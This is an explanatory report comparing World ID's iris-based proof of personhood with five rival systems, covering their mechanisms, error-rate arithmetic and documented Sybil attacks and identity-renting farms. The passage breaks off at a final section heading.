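# World ID and its rivals: six ways to prove that an online account belongs to one unique human

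## What is proof of personhood, and how does World ID provide it?

Proof of personhood is evidence that an online account belongs to a real human who has no other account in the same system. It does not have to show who that person is. Communities want this evidence when they distribute something once per person, such as a vote, a share of a grant or a basic income payment. World ID, a credential from the company Tools for Humanity, provides it by scanning people's irises. Five other systems, BrightID, Proof of Humanity, Idena, Human Passport and Humanity Protocol, try to provide it in other ways.

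Suppose a fund divides $100,000 equally among everyone who registers. A thousand people open one account each and expect $100. Then one more person writes a script that opens a thousand accounts. Each honest member now gets $50, and the person with the script collects $50,000. If the members also vote on next year's budget, that person casts half the votes. This is a Sybil attack, in which one person or program poses as many people to collect votes or payments meant to be limited to one per person. The attacker only needs to open many accounts easily, without breaking into anyone else's. A system's Sybil resistance is how hard it makes this attack.

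### Being human, being unique and being identified

A defence against the script could check whether someone is human, whether they have enrolled before, or who they are. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle in which visitors pick out traffic lights, tests only whether a human is present, and a patient attacker can solve a thousand of them. A passport check establishes who someone is, but it shows only roughly whether they have enrolled before, since some people hold two passports and many hold none. Proof of personhood requires someone to show that they are human and have enrolled only once, without giving their name.

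Not every service needs all of that. Dock, a digital identity company, says the requirement depends on the context. A bank or a benefits office can properly ask for government identity, while a social community may want to know only that its members are human, not whether each is unique. The fund in the example needs to know that each person is unique but doesn't need their names.

In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, the computer scientist Bryan Ford (2020) bases his argument on the distinction between identity and personhood. He describes identity as the attributes that tell people apart, such as name, nationality, wealth and education, which a system must ignore to follow "one person, one vote". People can lose or sell an identity, or have it stolen, but Ford argues that personhood should be as hard to lose as one's body. He sets four goals for any system that claims to establish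 personhood, and this report uses them to assess all six methods.

Inclusion means that any real person can take part, whatever their nationality, wealth, connections or technical skill, even if they own no digital device. Ford adds that someone who has lost every document, device and password should still be able to rebuild their standing from scratch. Equality means one person, one vote, with no way to buy more influence. That rules out phone numbers, internet addresses and credit cards as stand-ins for people, because anyone with money can get more of them. Security means that nobody should be able to misuse another person's credential, and that the group should keep out bots and invented people. Ford's definition of privacy includes both keeping personal data secret and letting people act on their true preferences, free from surveillance, bribery and coercion.

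Ford set these goals and used them to argue for his own proposal, the pseudonym party, a periodic gathering at which each attendee receives one anonymous digital token that expires at the next gathering. He judged that biometrics, social networks and government identity all fell short. He was also designing for elections, and a shop that wants to limit concert tickets to one per customer doesn't need a defence against coerced voting. The goals are still useful, partly because they conflict. A stricter search for duplicates serves equality but harms inclusion, because it also turns away some honest people. This conflict can be measured in World ID.

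### From the eye to the iris code

According to the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023), World's founders expected AI to create great wealth, destroy many jobs and make humans and bots almost impossible to tell apart. They therefore wanted a strong proof of personhood and a basic income to go with it. For the proof, World uses the Orb, a device that photographs a person's eyes and face.

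Enrolment starts on the user's phone, which generates a pair of cryptographic keys, one private and one public. According to the project's older whitepaper, which WorldDAO reproduces, the Orb then associates the public key with the user's iris code, a string of digits that the Orb computes from the iris image. To be useful for finding duplicates, the code has to be stable enough to match the same eye years later. Storing it is therefore sensitive, even though it carries no name and Tools for Humanity calls these codes anonymous.

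Two photographs of one eye never produce identical codes, because light, eyelids and gaze vary. The system therefore compares codes by their Hamming distance, the fraction of digits that differ. Codes from different eyes differ in about half their digits, as two series of coin flips would, and codes from the same eye differ in far fewer. World sets a threshold between these two levels. If the distance between a newcomer's code and any code from an earlier enrolment falls below the threshold, the system treats the newcomer as a duplicate.

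Tools for Humanity says that the Orb holds the data only in encrypted temporary memory, deletes all of it after the check, and leaves an encrypted copy on the user's own device. World calls this Personal Custody. According to the whitepaper text, as WorldDAO reproduces it, the phone's copy includes the images, the metadata and the iris code. By the company's account, the images go only to the phone. The iris code cannot stay only on the phone, because each new user's code has to be compared with it.

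### Comparing codes that nobody holds

World protects iris codes with a technique called secure multi-party computation. In May 2024, the Worldcoin Foundation and the cryptography firm TACEO introduced a system that splits each code into secret shares and gives them to different parties, and the foundation deleted its previous collection of codes, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Worldcoin Foundation Introduces SMPC System, Deletes Old Iris Codes*.

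A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose the secret digit 7 is split into three shares, 4, 9 and 4, which add up to 17. The last digit of the sum is the secret. Someone who holds only one or two of the shares learns nothing about the secret, because the missing shares could make that last digit anything. The three holders can still calculate with their shares. To add two secret digits, each holder adds their own two shares, and only the total of all three results reveals the answer. Comparing iris codes also requires multiplication, for which the parties must exchange messages. World's actual scheme is much more elaborate but works on the same principle.

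The design has since changed. In *World* (2024), the security auditor Least Authority reviewed a second version in November 2024 that raised the number of nodes from two to three and used a different sharing scheme. A further version, called anonymized multi-party computation (AMPC), followed in May 2025. According to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025), it improves privacy because nobody submits a whole iris code any more and the parties no longer see Hamming distances in the clear. Someone who could submit made-up codes and see the exact distance each time could reconstruct a stored code by changing one digit at a time and checking whether the distance rose or fell.

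AMPC can also make up to 50 million comparisons a second. If each enrolled person requires one comparison, searching 18 million people at that rate takes about a third of a second.

Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* lists four holders of the iris-code shares: the blockchain engineering company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and a centre at UC Berkeley. In *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, World told Forrester that there were three. Both accounts say that neither Tools for Humanity nor World's foundation runs a node. World adds that technical measures and contracts both prohibit the parties from sharing data with each other. This arrangement improves on one company with one database, but it is a weaker guarantee than deletion, because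 something derived from each iris persists outside the phone and the parties could rebuild the codes by pooling their shares.

### The key and the proof

If the search finds no match, the user's key is added to a public register, and the iris is not used again. In the original design, the register was a list of public keys on the Ethereum blockchain. Users proved they were on it with Semaphore, an Ethereum Foundation protocol that lets members of a group prove membership without revealing which member they are. A World spokesperson confirmed to The Block (2026) that Semaphore belongs to the previous version of World ID.

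World announced the current version, World ID 4.0, in April 2026. According to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*, it replaces a credential bound to one device with an account. The account is a record in a public registry. According to Coinlive, users can have several keys for several devices, replace or cancel a key, and choose to have a recovery agent in case they lose their keys. Ford's inclusion goal also includes this kind of recovery, but he wanted it for people who had prepared nothing in advance.

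To check that a user is a unique human, an app sends a request to the user's phone, which returns a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true, and it reveals nothing beyond that statement. Here the statement is roughly that the user controls a key belonging to some account in the registry, and that this account holds a valid credential. The registry is a Merkle tree, which condenses a long list into one short number by combining entries in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one number is left. A list of 18 million entries needs 25 levels, so the proof covers about 25 steps rather than 18 million, and it doesn't reveal which entry is the user's.

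That alone would not stop anyone from claiming a grant twice, since two anonymous proofs from the same person look unrelated. World ID prevents this with a nullifier, which *Crate world_id_primitives*, the reference for the protocol's core software library, defines as a one-time identifier derived from the user, the app and the action. For example, a shop that sells one ticket per person would store the nullifier from each purchase. If the same person tried to buy again in the same sale, they would produce the same nullifier, and the shop would refuse. On a dating site, that person would produce a different nullifier because the app and action are different, so the shop and the site would find no matches if they compared their lists.

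If anyone could compute nullifiers from the public registry, they could trace one to its account by trying every account in turn. World ID 4.0 therefore uses separate nodes to help generate the nullifier with an oblivious pseudorandom function, in which one side contributes a secret key without learning what the other side is calculating. Apps that need to recognize a returning user, and not just block a second claim, can use a reusable session identifier. According to the documentation, the session version of the nullifier does not guarantee uniqueness as the ordinary one does.

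Worldcoin promises in its developer guide that nobody, including the project's own contributors, can link a user across apps or learn a person's iris code. The promise about linking covers only the proof, so a user who gives two sites the same email address still links the accounts. The proof also doesn't establish that the person holding the phone is the person who visited the Orb, so an account that its owner has sold or rented out still produces valid proofs.

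### The arithmetic of uniqueness

The cryptography protects the result of one check, whether a newcomer's iris has been through the system before, and that result can be wrong. Let *f* be the false match rate, the probability that a single comparison mistakes two different people for the same person. The system compares a newcomer with all *N* people already enrolled. If errors are independent, the chance of no false match is (1 − *f*)^*N*, so the system wrongly rejects an honest newcomer with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. The rates below are illustrative, with *N* set at 18 million, close to World's present size.

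| False match rate per comparison | Expected false matches per newcomer | Chance of wrongful rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) | 18 | near certainty |
| 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 0.018 | about 1.8% |
| 1 in a trillion (10⁻¹²) | 0.000018 | about 0.002% |

An error rate of one in a million would be superb in a phone lock, which checks against one stored template, but it would make enrolment impossible in a system that searches 18 million people. The total number of honest people wrongly rejected, who would look like cheats to the operators, also grows with the square of the membership. It is roughly *fN*²/2, where *f* is the error rate and *N* is the number of members. By the time membership reached 18 million, a rate of one in a billion would have turned away about 162,000 honest people, and one in a trillion about 162. At eight billion members, even a rate of one in a trillion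 would give the last newcomer a 0.8% chance of rejection, and some 32 million people would have been wrongly rejected along the way.

Irises work better than faces here because they produce far fewer false matches. A good benchmark for face recognition, across varied conditions and image qualities, is one false match in a thousand comparisons, which would give each newcomer to World about 18,000 false matches. John Daugman, the Cambridge computer scientist who invented the standard method of iris recognition, ran 200 billion comparisons among 632,500 iris images from a border-crossing programme in the Middle East, covering 152 nationalities. With reasonable thresholds, he found a false match rate below one in 200 billion. At that rate, the formula gives a newcomer among 18 million people at most about a 1 in 11,000 risk of a false match.

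People also have two irises. If a false match required both irises to match, and errors in the two eyes were independent, a false match rate of one in a million per eye would become one in a trillion per person.

Daugman, however, tested his algorithms on images from border cameras, and the Orb has different optics and software. World's error rates depend on the Orb's images and software and on the match threshold World applies. With a stricter definition of a match, World wrongly rejects fewer newcomers but lets more people enroll again.

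### Three levels of proof in late 2026

World had verified about 17.9 million people by April 2026, or roughly 0.2% of humanity. Axios reported in *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) that World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. The April redesign came with a push to add World ID to services people already use. In *The New World ID* (2026), the Worldcoin Foundation listed Docusign, Okta, Tinder, Vercel and Zoom among its partners.

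The redesign also made the Orb one option among three. According to Biometric Update, a selfie gives low assurance, an official identity document medium and an Orb scan high. For the middle level, the user's phone reads the chip in a government document. Each company chooses which level to require. World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, conceded to TechCrunch that Selfie Check "has limits", as quoted by Claw Times. One likely limit is the number of faces it would have to tell apart. A selfie may be decent evidence that a live human is holding the phone, but it is poor evidence that this human is not already among 18 million others. The document check, like any passport check, can count documents more reliably than people. An app's statement that it uses World ID therefore no longer shows which of the three checks it requires.

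On 16 October 2026 World announced that its separate World ID app was available in more than 150 countries. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* describes three kinds of proof in the app. Proof of Presence needs only a quick check on the phone. Proof of Attributes can confirm an age or nationality from government credentials without revealing who the holder is. Proof of Human, which shows that the holder is a unique person, still requires a visit to an Orb. In April the company was adding Orbs in New York, Los Angeles and San Francisco and offering to bring them to users. Someone who downloads the app in a country without Orbs can use it to prove their nationality, but not to claim one person's share of the fund.

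## How do the five rivals decide that someone is a unique human?

World ID scans the iris, while its five rivals rely on other evidence. BrightID uses acquaintances, Proof of Humanity a public video that strangers can dispute, Idena puzzles that everyone solves at the same time, Human Passport a points score, and Humanity Protocol a palm scan. Three of these names are easy to confuse. Proof of Humanity is a public registry developed by the Kleros Cooperative, Humanity Protocol is a separate project with its own token, and Human Passport is the former Gitcoin Passport. human.tech's *Proof of Personhood Explained* notes that people also use "proof of humanity" loosely to mean proof of personhood in general.

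Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, reviewed seven early projects, including BrightID, Idena and the plan for Proof of Humanity. They argued that proving someone is a unique human requires something that a person can easily produce once but not twice, and that a machine can't easily imitate. In Bitcoin, influence depends on computing power, and in other blockchains it depends on money, so the rich get more say. The seven projects mostly used vouching, voting and puzzles. Voting had already failed once, in HumanityDAO, where members voted on applicants' social media profiles. About 640 people joined, but it closed in January 2020 after repeated attacks, including a change to its software that made joining too expensive. Two of the review's four authors worked for the Democracy Earth Foundation, which was developing another of the seven projects.

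Suppose that Rosa wants one share of the fund described earlier. What she has to produce depends on which system the fund uses.

### BrightID: people who know her

Rosa installs the free BrightID app and connects with people she knows. According to BrightID's *Universal Proof of Uniqueness* (2020), only the people making a connection see each other's names and photos. BrightID uses her place in the social graph, the map of who is connected to whom, as proof that she is a unique human.

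In the original design, software starts from seeds, a few accounts that the project already trusts, and spreads trust outward along the connections between accounts. Suppose an attacker creates 1,000 accounts, connects them to each other, and persuades three real members to connect with one account each. If each real member holds one unit of trust and divides it equally among 20 connections, the three links carry 0.15 units to the attacker's accounts in one round. That is 0.00015 units per account, and creating another 1,000 accounts would halve that amount. To bring in more trust, the attacker has to persuade more real people to connect.

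The same arithmetic works against Rosa if nobody she knows has a link to the trusted core, because a village of real people who know only each other looks much like an invented cluster. Siddarth and colleagues found that in July 2020, groups outside BrightID's small core had no established way to verify themselves, although newcomers could form links at weekly online meetings. They also described an attack that graph analysis may not detect, in which one person forms real relationships under different names in separate social circles.

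In BrightID's current system, Aura, human evaluators decide. Rosa still needs only the app, but someone who knows her, called a player, now judges whether this is her only BrightID account. The player can see how close their connection is, whether Rosa has set up account recovery and when she last used the app. According to BrightID's *Subject Profile*, the player then chooses a confidence level from "Low" to "Very High".

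Trainers evaluate the players, and managers evaluate the trainers and each other. If someone performs badly or joins an attack, others mark them down until their evaluations no longer affect anyone's verification, according to BrightID's *Features*. Aura still uses graph analysis to rank the small group of managers. Their scores come from an adapted version of SybilRank, an algorithm for finding fake accounts in a social graph, according to BrightID's *Managers*. An attacker now has to deceive or recruit evaluators, not just collect careless friends.

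BrightID describes itself as a public good and publishes its code. The 2020 review listed its governance as a decentralized autonomous organization, in which members vote and software carries out the result, but noted that the founding team still chose the computers that managed the registry. BrightID continues to invite people to join Aura and does not ask them for a document, selfie or biometric scan.

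### Proof of Humanity: a public video and a deposit

Rosa connects a crypto wallet, the software that holds her keys and funds, and submits a photo and a name she is known by. She also records a video of herself holding up her wallet address and declaring that she is a real human who is not already registered. Kleros' *Proof of Humanity 2.0 Tutorial* warns applicants that this publicly links the wallet to their identity. She pays a deposit and gets it back if the registry accepts her.

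Next, a registered member must vouch for her. One vouch is enough, according to Kleros' *Proof of Humanity FAQ*, and each member's vouch can support only one pending applicant at a time. Anyone then has three and a half days to challenge her profile. Kleros' *Proof of Humanity 2.0 Integration Guide* lists four grounds: an incorrect submission, identity theft, a Sybil attack, and the applicant's death. The deposit gives challengers a reason to look for fakes and helps cover the cost of a dispute. If a challenge for identity theft or a Sybil attack succeeds, everyone who vouched for the applicant loses their place in the registry.

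Rosa's face and voice stay on public display, so anyone who recognizes them in a second application can challenge it. Someone has to notice the duplicate, whereas World searches all earlier enrolments automatically. Having every applicant say the same sentence makes two recordings of one voice easier to match, according to the 2023 forum post *The way forward for Proof Of Humanity (Origin)*. The video requirement excludes people who cannot speak and those whose religion forbids them to show their face.

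Kleros, a blockchain service for settling disputes, rules on contested applications. Jurors stake its token, PNK, for a chance of selection, and a larger stake improves that chance. Jurors who vote with the majority receive fees and a share of the stakes lost by those who voted against it, according to Wolters Kluwer's *What can mediators learn from Kleros*. A critic in Oxford Law Blogs (2026) objects that such a system replaces judgement with prediction. That objection is weaker here than in a contract dispute, because when two videos plainly show the same face, the safest prediction is that most jurors will say so.

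A rich attacker could try to gain jury seats by buying and staking many tokens. To counter this, Kleros lets anyone appeal, and each appeal goes to a larger jury. If jurors are drawn at random in proportion to their stakes, an attacker with a fifth of the staked tokens has about a 10% chance of filling at least two of three seats, but only about a 0.4% chance of filling at least eight of fifteen. An attacker with more than half the staked tokens would be likely to win at every stage.

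Kleros launched the registry in 2021. Kleros and the Democracy Earth Foundation built its first application, a basic-income token for everyone registered, according to Kleros' *Proof of Humanity*. The first version registered almost 19,000 people. Members later split the project into two branches, Origin and Open, after an internal dispute.

Version 2, which belongs to the Origin branch, runs on Ethereum and on Gnosis Chain, where transaction fees are lower. Lower fees allow smaller deposits, because much of the deposit compensates challengers and jurors for those fees. Version 2 also gives each person a permanent ID separate from their wallet. If Rosa loses her wallet, she can have its address removed and register a new one under the same ID. Each registration lasts a year, and renewal requires another vouch and deposit. In January 2026, Kleros (2026) offered 1,200 PNK to each of the first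 10,000 people to register, and registration was still open in May.

### Idena: everyone at the screen at once

Rosa needs an invitation from an existing Idena member, and she has to be at her screen at exactly 15:00 UTC on the day of a ceremony. Idena warns that she can fail if she is even one minute late. It doesn't ask for her name or face.

At the start of the ceremony, she gets two minutes to solve six flips. A flip shows four pictures in two orders, only one of which tells a sensible story. Other participants make the flips from pairs of random words. After the two minutes, participants review the flips in a longer session, and an answer counts as correct if at least about two-thirds agree on it. In 2020, people solved about 95% of flips correctly and the best AI attempts managed 60% to 76%, according to Siddarth and colleagues. Those figures are too old to show how today's AI models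 would do.

The shared start time makes it hard for one person to validate several accounts. With six flips in 120 seconds, Rosa has 20 seconds per flip for one account, 10 for two accounts, and two for ten. If people could take the test whenever they liked, she could validate 30 accounts in an hour without working any faster. *Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, estimates from anecdotal evidence that a few unusually quick people can manage two accounts and very few can manage three. Nikulin is a founder of Idena. A contributor to a forum thread, *Can anyone come up with attacks for Idena?*, guessed that some people, especially with practice, could work five times faster than the test requires, solving each flip in four seconds. The contributor added that participants could also make the flips too easy, which would give everyone time for more accounts.

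Passing once makes Rosa a "newbie". After two ceremonies she can become "verified", which gives her a vote, and after four she can become "human". Ceremonies take place every one to three weeks, less often as the network grows. Members who miss or fail several in a row lose their status.

Members earn tokens for passing ceremonies and for helping to run the blockchain. Idena locks 20% of these rewards as a stake, and withdrawing the stake destroys the identity. This makes accounts hard to sell, because the seller still knows the private key. If Rosa sells an account that has earned 1,000 tokens, the buyer has to trust her not to withdraw the 200 in its stake. Idena holds back another 60% of newbies' earnings until they become verified. The stake does not stop people from renting out their identities, because the owner can keep attending ceremonies on the renter's behalf.

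Idena launched in August 2019 as an open-source project. Siddarth and colleagues described its creators as an anonymous group of engineers and computer scientists. In May 2022, Idena moved towards a system that also gives weight to staked money, though the weight grows more slowly than the stake. Ohlhaver and colleagues checked the rules in December 2023. It is unclear how many people still attend the ceremonies in late 2026.

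### Human Passport: enough points

Human Passport combines many kinds of evidence. Rosa connects her wallet and collects stamps, each for verifying one piece of evidence, such as a phone number, a government document or a history of blockchain activity. Each stamp is worth points, and the total is her score. By default she needs 20 points to pass, according to Holonym Foundation's *Human Passport*, but each project can set its own pass mark.

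In an invented example, a document check is worth 12 points, blockchain activity 6 and a phone number 3. Rosa has all three and passes with 21 points. She then opens a second account with another phone number and another active wallet. If the same document can't count twice, this account gets only 9 points and fails. Her neighbour, an honest person with a phone number and an active wallet but no document, also gets 9 and fails. The score makes duplicates harder to create, but here it rejects an honest person's first account along with Rosa's second.

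Lowering the pass mark enough to admit the neighbour also lets in the duplicate. Projects have chosen different marks. TheDAO Security Fund accepted donors with a stamp score of at least 15 for a funding round in April and May 2026. The blockchain company Plume asked suspicious accounts to score above 20 for its token giveaway.

The funding round also accepted donors with a score of at least 50 from a separate system that needs no action from the user. It analyses a wallet's past transactions on five blockchains and estimates how likely the owner is to be human. If it finds too little data, it scores the wallet minus one and the user must collect stamps instead. Human-looking transactions are weak evidence of uniqueness because one person can make normal transactions from two wallets.

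Holonym argues that a system with one method fails completely if someone defeats that method, whereas a score based on many checks weakens gradually. It does so only if no single stamp provides most of the points. In June 2026 Human Passport added a check that reads a passport's chip with a phone, as World's middle level of verification does. A free check is valid for three months and a $3 check for a year. According to Holonym Foundation (2026), the passport check and Human Passport's two other government document checks all earn the same stamp, so Rosa can collect the points only once.

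The service began as Gitcoin Passport. Gitcoin is a crowdfunding platform for open-source software that gives extra money to projects with many individual donors, so its donors had a reason to pose as several people. Biometric Update's *Holonym acquires Gitcoin Passport in proof-of-personhood expansion* reported in February 2025 that Holonym had bought the service for $10 million and renamed it. Holonym dates the purchase to December 2024. By June 2026, 2.18 million accounts had completed at least one check, but Holonym notes that this is not the number with a passing score.

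### Humanity Protocol: the palm of the hand

Humanity Protocol is the closest of the five to World because it also measures the body. Terence Kwok founded the project, which has a foundation and a token called H. In February 2025 it was still planning its palm biometrics. According to CryptoSlate's *Humanity Protocol's H crash exposes the private keys*, published after a theft of the project's tokens in June 2026, the project's documentation describes palm-print enrolment, vein mapping with a scanner, and zero-knowledge proofs.

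Rosa would begin with her palm print, the pattern of lines and ridges on the skin. A vein scan records the pattern of veins beneath the skin. The scanner generally shines near-infrared light on the hand, and the veins appear as dark lines because the blood in them absorbs the light. An ordinary photograph shows little of this pattern, so someone with a picture of Rosa's open hand could copy her palm print more easily than her vein pattern.

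After enrolment, Rosa would hold a verifiable credential, which is a digitally signed statement. Like World ID users, she could use a zero-knowledge proof to show apps that her credential is valid.

To find duplicates by palm alone, the system would have to compare Rosa's palm with every palm already enrolled. As with irises, an honest newcomer would be more likely to be wrongly rejected as more people enrolled.

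To make these comparisons, the system would also need to keep something derived from each earlier palm, as World does with irises. CryptoSlate does not report who compares the palms in Humanity Protocol or where the palm data is stored. We can't infer either from the zero-knowledge proofs, because Rosa uses them only after she gets a credential, and the search for duplicates has to happen before that.

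## Which systems keep out fake, duplicate and rented identities?

Someone who wants several shares of the fund can build a machine that passes as a human, enrol more than once, or pay real people to pass the check and hand over their accounts. The best-documented damage has come from paid handovers, especially in Idena, and none of the six systems has a complete defence against them.

### Machines that pass as people

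Researchers can score answers to Idena's flips, which makes the flips a convenient test of how well machines imitate people. In *FLIP Reasoning Challenge*, Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer (2025) collected 11,674 flips from Idena's early ceremonies and left out those on which participants had not agreed. In most of their tests, one AI model described each picture, and a language model then read the descriptions and chose between the two orders.

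Guessing gets half the flips right. The best open model got 75.5% right, and the best closed one, GPT-4 Turbo, got 77.9%. Combining the answers of 15 models raised the figure to 85.2%. Idena's participants answered 95.3% correctly, but that figure is slightly inflated because the participants' own majority decides which answer is correct.

At those rates, the number of machines that would get in depends on the pass mark. According to Idena's *FAQ*, a participant needs at least 60% in the timed session of six flips, 75% over their last ten timed sessions, and 75% in the longer session of 25 to 30 flips. A newcomer has no earlier timed sessions, so the 75% average applies to the first one alone and requires 4.5 points out of 6. That usually means five right answers, although a wrong answer still earns half a point if agreement on the flip was weak. The table assumes that answers are independent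 and that the longer session has 28 flips.

| Who solves the flips | Accuracy per flip | Chance of at least 5 of 6 | Chance of also getting at least 21 of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 50% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| Best single model | 77.9% | 60% | 44% |
| 15 models combined | 85.2% | 78% | 75% |
| People | 95.3% | 97% | 97% |

The longer session stops guessers, but it would not have stopped these models. A bot with a 44% chance of passing needs a little over two invitations for each account it creates, and Idena slows a farm of such bots mainly by rationing invitations. None of the models could have sustained the 92% score that Idena requires for its top status, "human", but the "verified" status, which carries a vote, requires only 75%. The shared start time doesn't stop bots either, because one operator can run hundreds of copies of a model at once.

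Even so, Ohlhaver and colleagues report that no bots succeeded in creating fake accounts between August 2019 and May 2022. That record covers an earlier generation of AI. Plesner and colleagues also tested models that are now old, and they left out o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, because of its cost and technical problems. The flips in their study date from before August 2022, when Idena began adding noise to the pictures to confuse image recognition.

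The closest result from 2026 is from *Order Matters*, a benchmark that tests a different task, putting the shuffled panels of Chinese memes back in order. Gemini 3.1 Pro managed this 75.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 57.8%. Four pictures can be arranged in 24 orders, while a flip offers only two, so 75% is much harder to reach on such a task than on flips. The scores don't convert into flip scores, because memes rely on jokes and text that flips avoid, but it would be unwise to assume that flips still keep machines out.

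Generated video creates a different problem for Proof of Humanity, because the registry catches duplicates when someone recognizes a face, and an invented face resembles nobody already registered. The applicant still needs a vouch from a member, but an attacker who gets one fake account accepted can use it to vouch for the next. If every fake vouches for one more during each challenge period of three and a half days, the number doubles each period and one fake becomes 1,024 in 35 days. This is an upper limit, since the attacker has to fund every deposit and avoid every challenge, but the registry still depends heavily on people spotting the early fakes.

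Vouching over a video call has a similar weakness. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a call on which every other participant was a deepfake, a case World uses to promote its own product (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). A BrightID evaluator who regularly meets Rosa in person would be much harder to fool than one who knows her only through video calls.

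The Orb has an advantage over a video call because the attacker doesn't control the camera. Ohlhaver and colleagues say its defences include heat sensors and lidar, which measures depth. They also quote World's whitepaper, in which the project said it expected that determined attackers might spoof or compromise an Orb. If an artificial iris got past the sensors, the search for duplicates would find no match, and the attacker could return with a new pattern. Forrester describes a successful attempt to fool an iris scanner and thinks the personal version of the Orb, planned for 2026, will probably have the same problem.

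An attacker using their own phone can try to feed the camera a recording or change the software that reads it. World's whitepaper acknowledges this weakness in face checks. Palm prints would have the same weakness if Humanity Protocol accepted them from users' own phones.

### One person with several accounts

World's iris search is the most direct defence against duplicates, but the error rates given earlier measure how often it wrongly rejects honest newcomers. A cheat benefits from the opposite error, where two scans of the same eye differ enough to pass as two people, and could try to cause it, for example with a patterned contact lens. The number of people who hold two World IDs therefore depends on how often the Orb misses a returning eye at World's chosen threshold, and on whether it detects tampering.

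Idena relies on the limits of human speed to stop one person from running many accounts. A contributor to *Can anyone come up with attacks for Idena?* said a flip usually takes 12 to 15 seconds, which leaves most people time for only one account. The estimates of how many accounts a quick person can manage all assume that people work unaided. Someone using an AI model to suggest answers would only have to check them, and could run more accounts than the designers allowed for.

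The possible attack on BrightID described earlier, in which one person uses different names in separate social circles, would also be hard for Aura to stop. Its evaluators would have to discover that two accounts vouched for by different groups of friends belong to the same person, and the two groups may never have met.

Proof of Humanity at least leaves a public record when someone disputes a profile. Ohlhaver and colleagues say that both Worldcoin and Proof of Humanity have been riddled with exploits, and they cite evidence filed in one Kleros case that accuses a profile's owner of "sock puppeteering", or operating accounts under false identities. One accusation is weak support for such a broad claim. Disputes alone also cannot show how many duplicates the registry contains, because they cover only challenged profiles.

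Human Passport has changed its scoring as attackers adapt. In January, its *Stamp re-weight* (2026) announced the retirement of the BrightID and Idena stamps because of "low activity and recurring verification issues". It also raised the biometric stamp from 5 points to 6 and a stamp for an identity and sanctions check from 1 to 3. The announcement said that people who already held the retired stamps would keep the points until the stamps expired, 90 days after verification. A later page, *Idena Stamp (Retired)*, says instead that the Idena stamp no longer counts.

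Passport did not accuse either system of letting fake accounts through, and "low activity" may mean only that few people used the stamps. The new weights also don't consistently favour evidence of uniqueness. The same update raised the Discord stamp from 0.516 points to 2.8 and introduced a stamp for the gaming platform Steam, also worth 2.8. Together they are worth 5.6 points, nearly as much as the biometric stamp and more than a quarter of the usual pass mark of 20. As Passport argues, a long gaming history is hard to invent in bulk, but it doesn't prove uniqueness, because some people have two Steam accounts.

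Human Passport allows only one wallet per person. According to its *HUMN Points FAQ*, users who move their stamps or identity checks to another wallet lose eligibility on the first. This doesn't stop them from collecting different evidence for a second wallet.

### The people behind Idena's accounts

The fullest evidence on rented identities is the study of Idena by Ohlhaver and colleagues, which covers August 2019 to May 2022. They initially had only public transaction records, Discord and Telegram posts, and private messages that pool operators had sent to the Idena team. They noticed groups of accounts sending their rewards to the same wallet at the same moment. The money then went to exchanges and never back to the participants. This pattern suggested that someone else held the accounts' private keys.

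In December 2020 a Russian operator confirmed the suspicion, having found more than 500 people willing to attend ceremonies, or to recruit others who would, for payment in local currency. Modified versions of Idena's software hid the private key from the person solving the flips. An Indonesian operator later turned out to have more than 1,400 paid accounts, and an Egyptian one posted images of children taking part. It was unclear whether the children were paid or thought they were playing a game.

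Idena's locked stake deters people from buying identities because the seller keeps a copy of the key, but these operators had held the keys from the start. The participants only spent half an hour on each round.

An account typically earned between $2 and $14 per round in the later period, according to the study. It is unknown how much of that reward the participants received. The study puts the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. An operator who paid the Indonesian rate for half an hour would spend $0.36 and keep $1.64 of even a $2 reward, before other costs.

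Idena tried to warn participants by putting watermarks on the puzzles, with little effect. In March 2021 it allowed accounts to form pools openly, hoping at least to see how large the pools were. This also made the farms more profitable. A pool's profit is the ceremony and mining rewards its accounts earn, minus the cost of participants' time and of keeping computers connected to the network. The change let a whole pool share one connection, where each account had previously needed its own. If a connection cost $1 per round, a pool of 500 accounts would save $499.

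Pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network in June 2021 to 61% in May 2022, while accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%. Researchers examined by hand all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts, looking for accounts that acted at the same moment and for rewards and stakes that ended up with the operator. Each pool showed signs that an outsider controlled the keys, with minor exceptions in the flow of money. Transfers between pools showed that some had the same owner, which left 23 separate entities.

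By May 2022 those 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of all accounts and the distribution of about 48% of rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards. The network had peaked a month earlier at 15,778 accounts.

Idena protected its votes much better than its rewards, because it gave each pool a single vote. Accounts outside pools had about 89% of the voting power, and pools with more than 15 accounts had about 2.4%. An operator could have withdrawn accounts from a pool and regained their votes after three rounds, but the researchers did not observe anyone doing so.

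Two of the three authors, Nikulin and Berman, held Idena's token, and Nikulin is one of its founders. Ohlhaver held none and received no payment for the paper. The 40% figure is more credible because a founder, who has little reason to exaggerate how far outsiders had captured the project, helped report it. Nikulin and Berman's stake in Idena is also a reason for caution about the finding that bots never got through and the conclusion that the fault lies in proof of personhood generally, not in Idena's design.

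The evidence for the 40% also varies in strength. Operators who openly said they paid people controlled about 14% of accounts. For the rest, the paper infers paid or uninformed participation from who controlled the keys. Some participants might have handed over their keys willingly to avoid managing them, but the paper considers this unlikely because it found no advertising for such a service and no complaints from dissatisfied customers. It did not examine 84 smaller pools, which held another 21.5% of accounts, so the true share could be higher.

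### Buying, renting and lending a World ID

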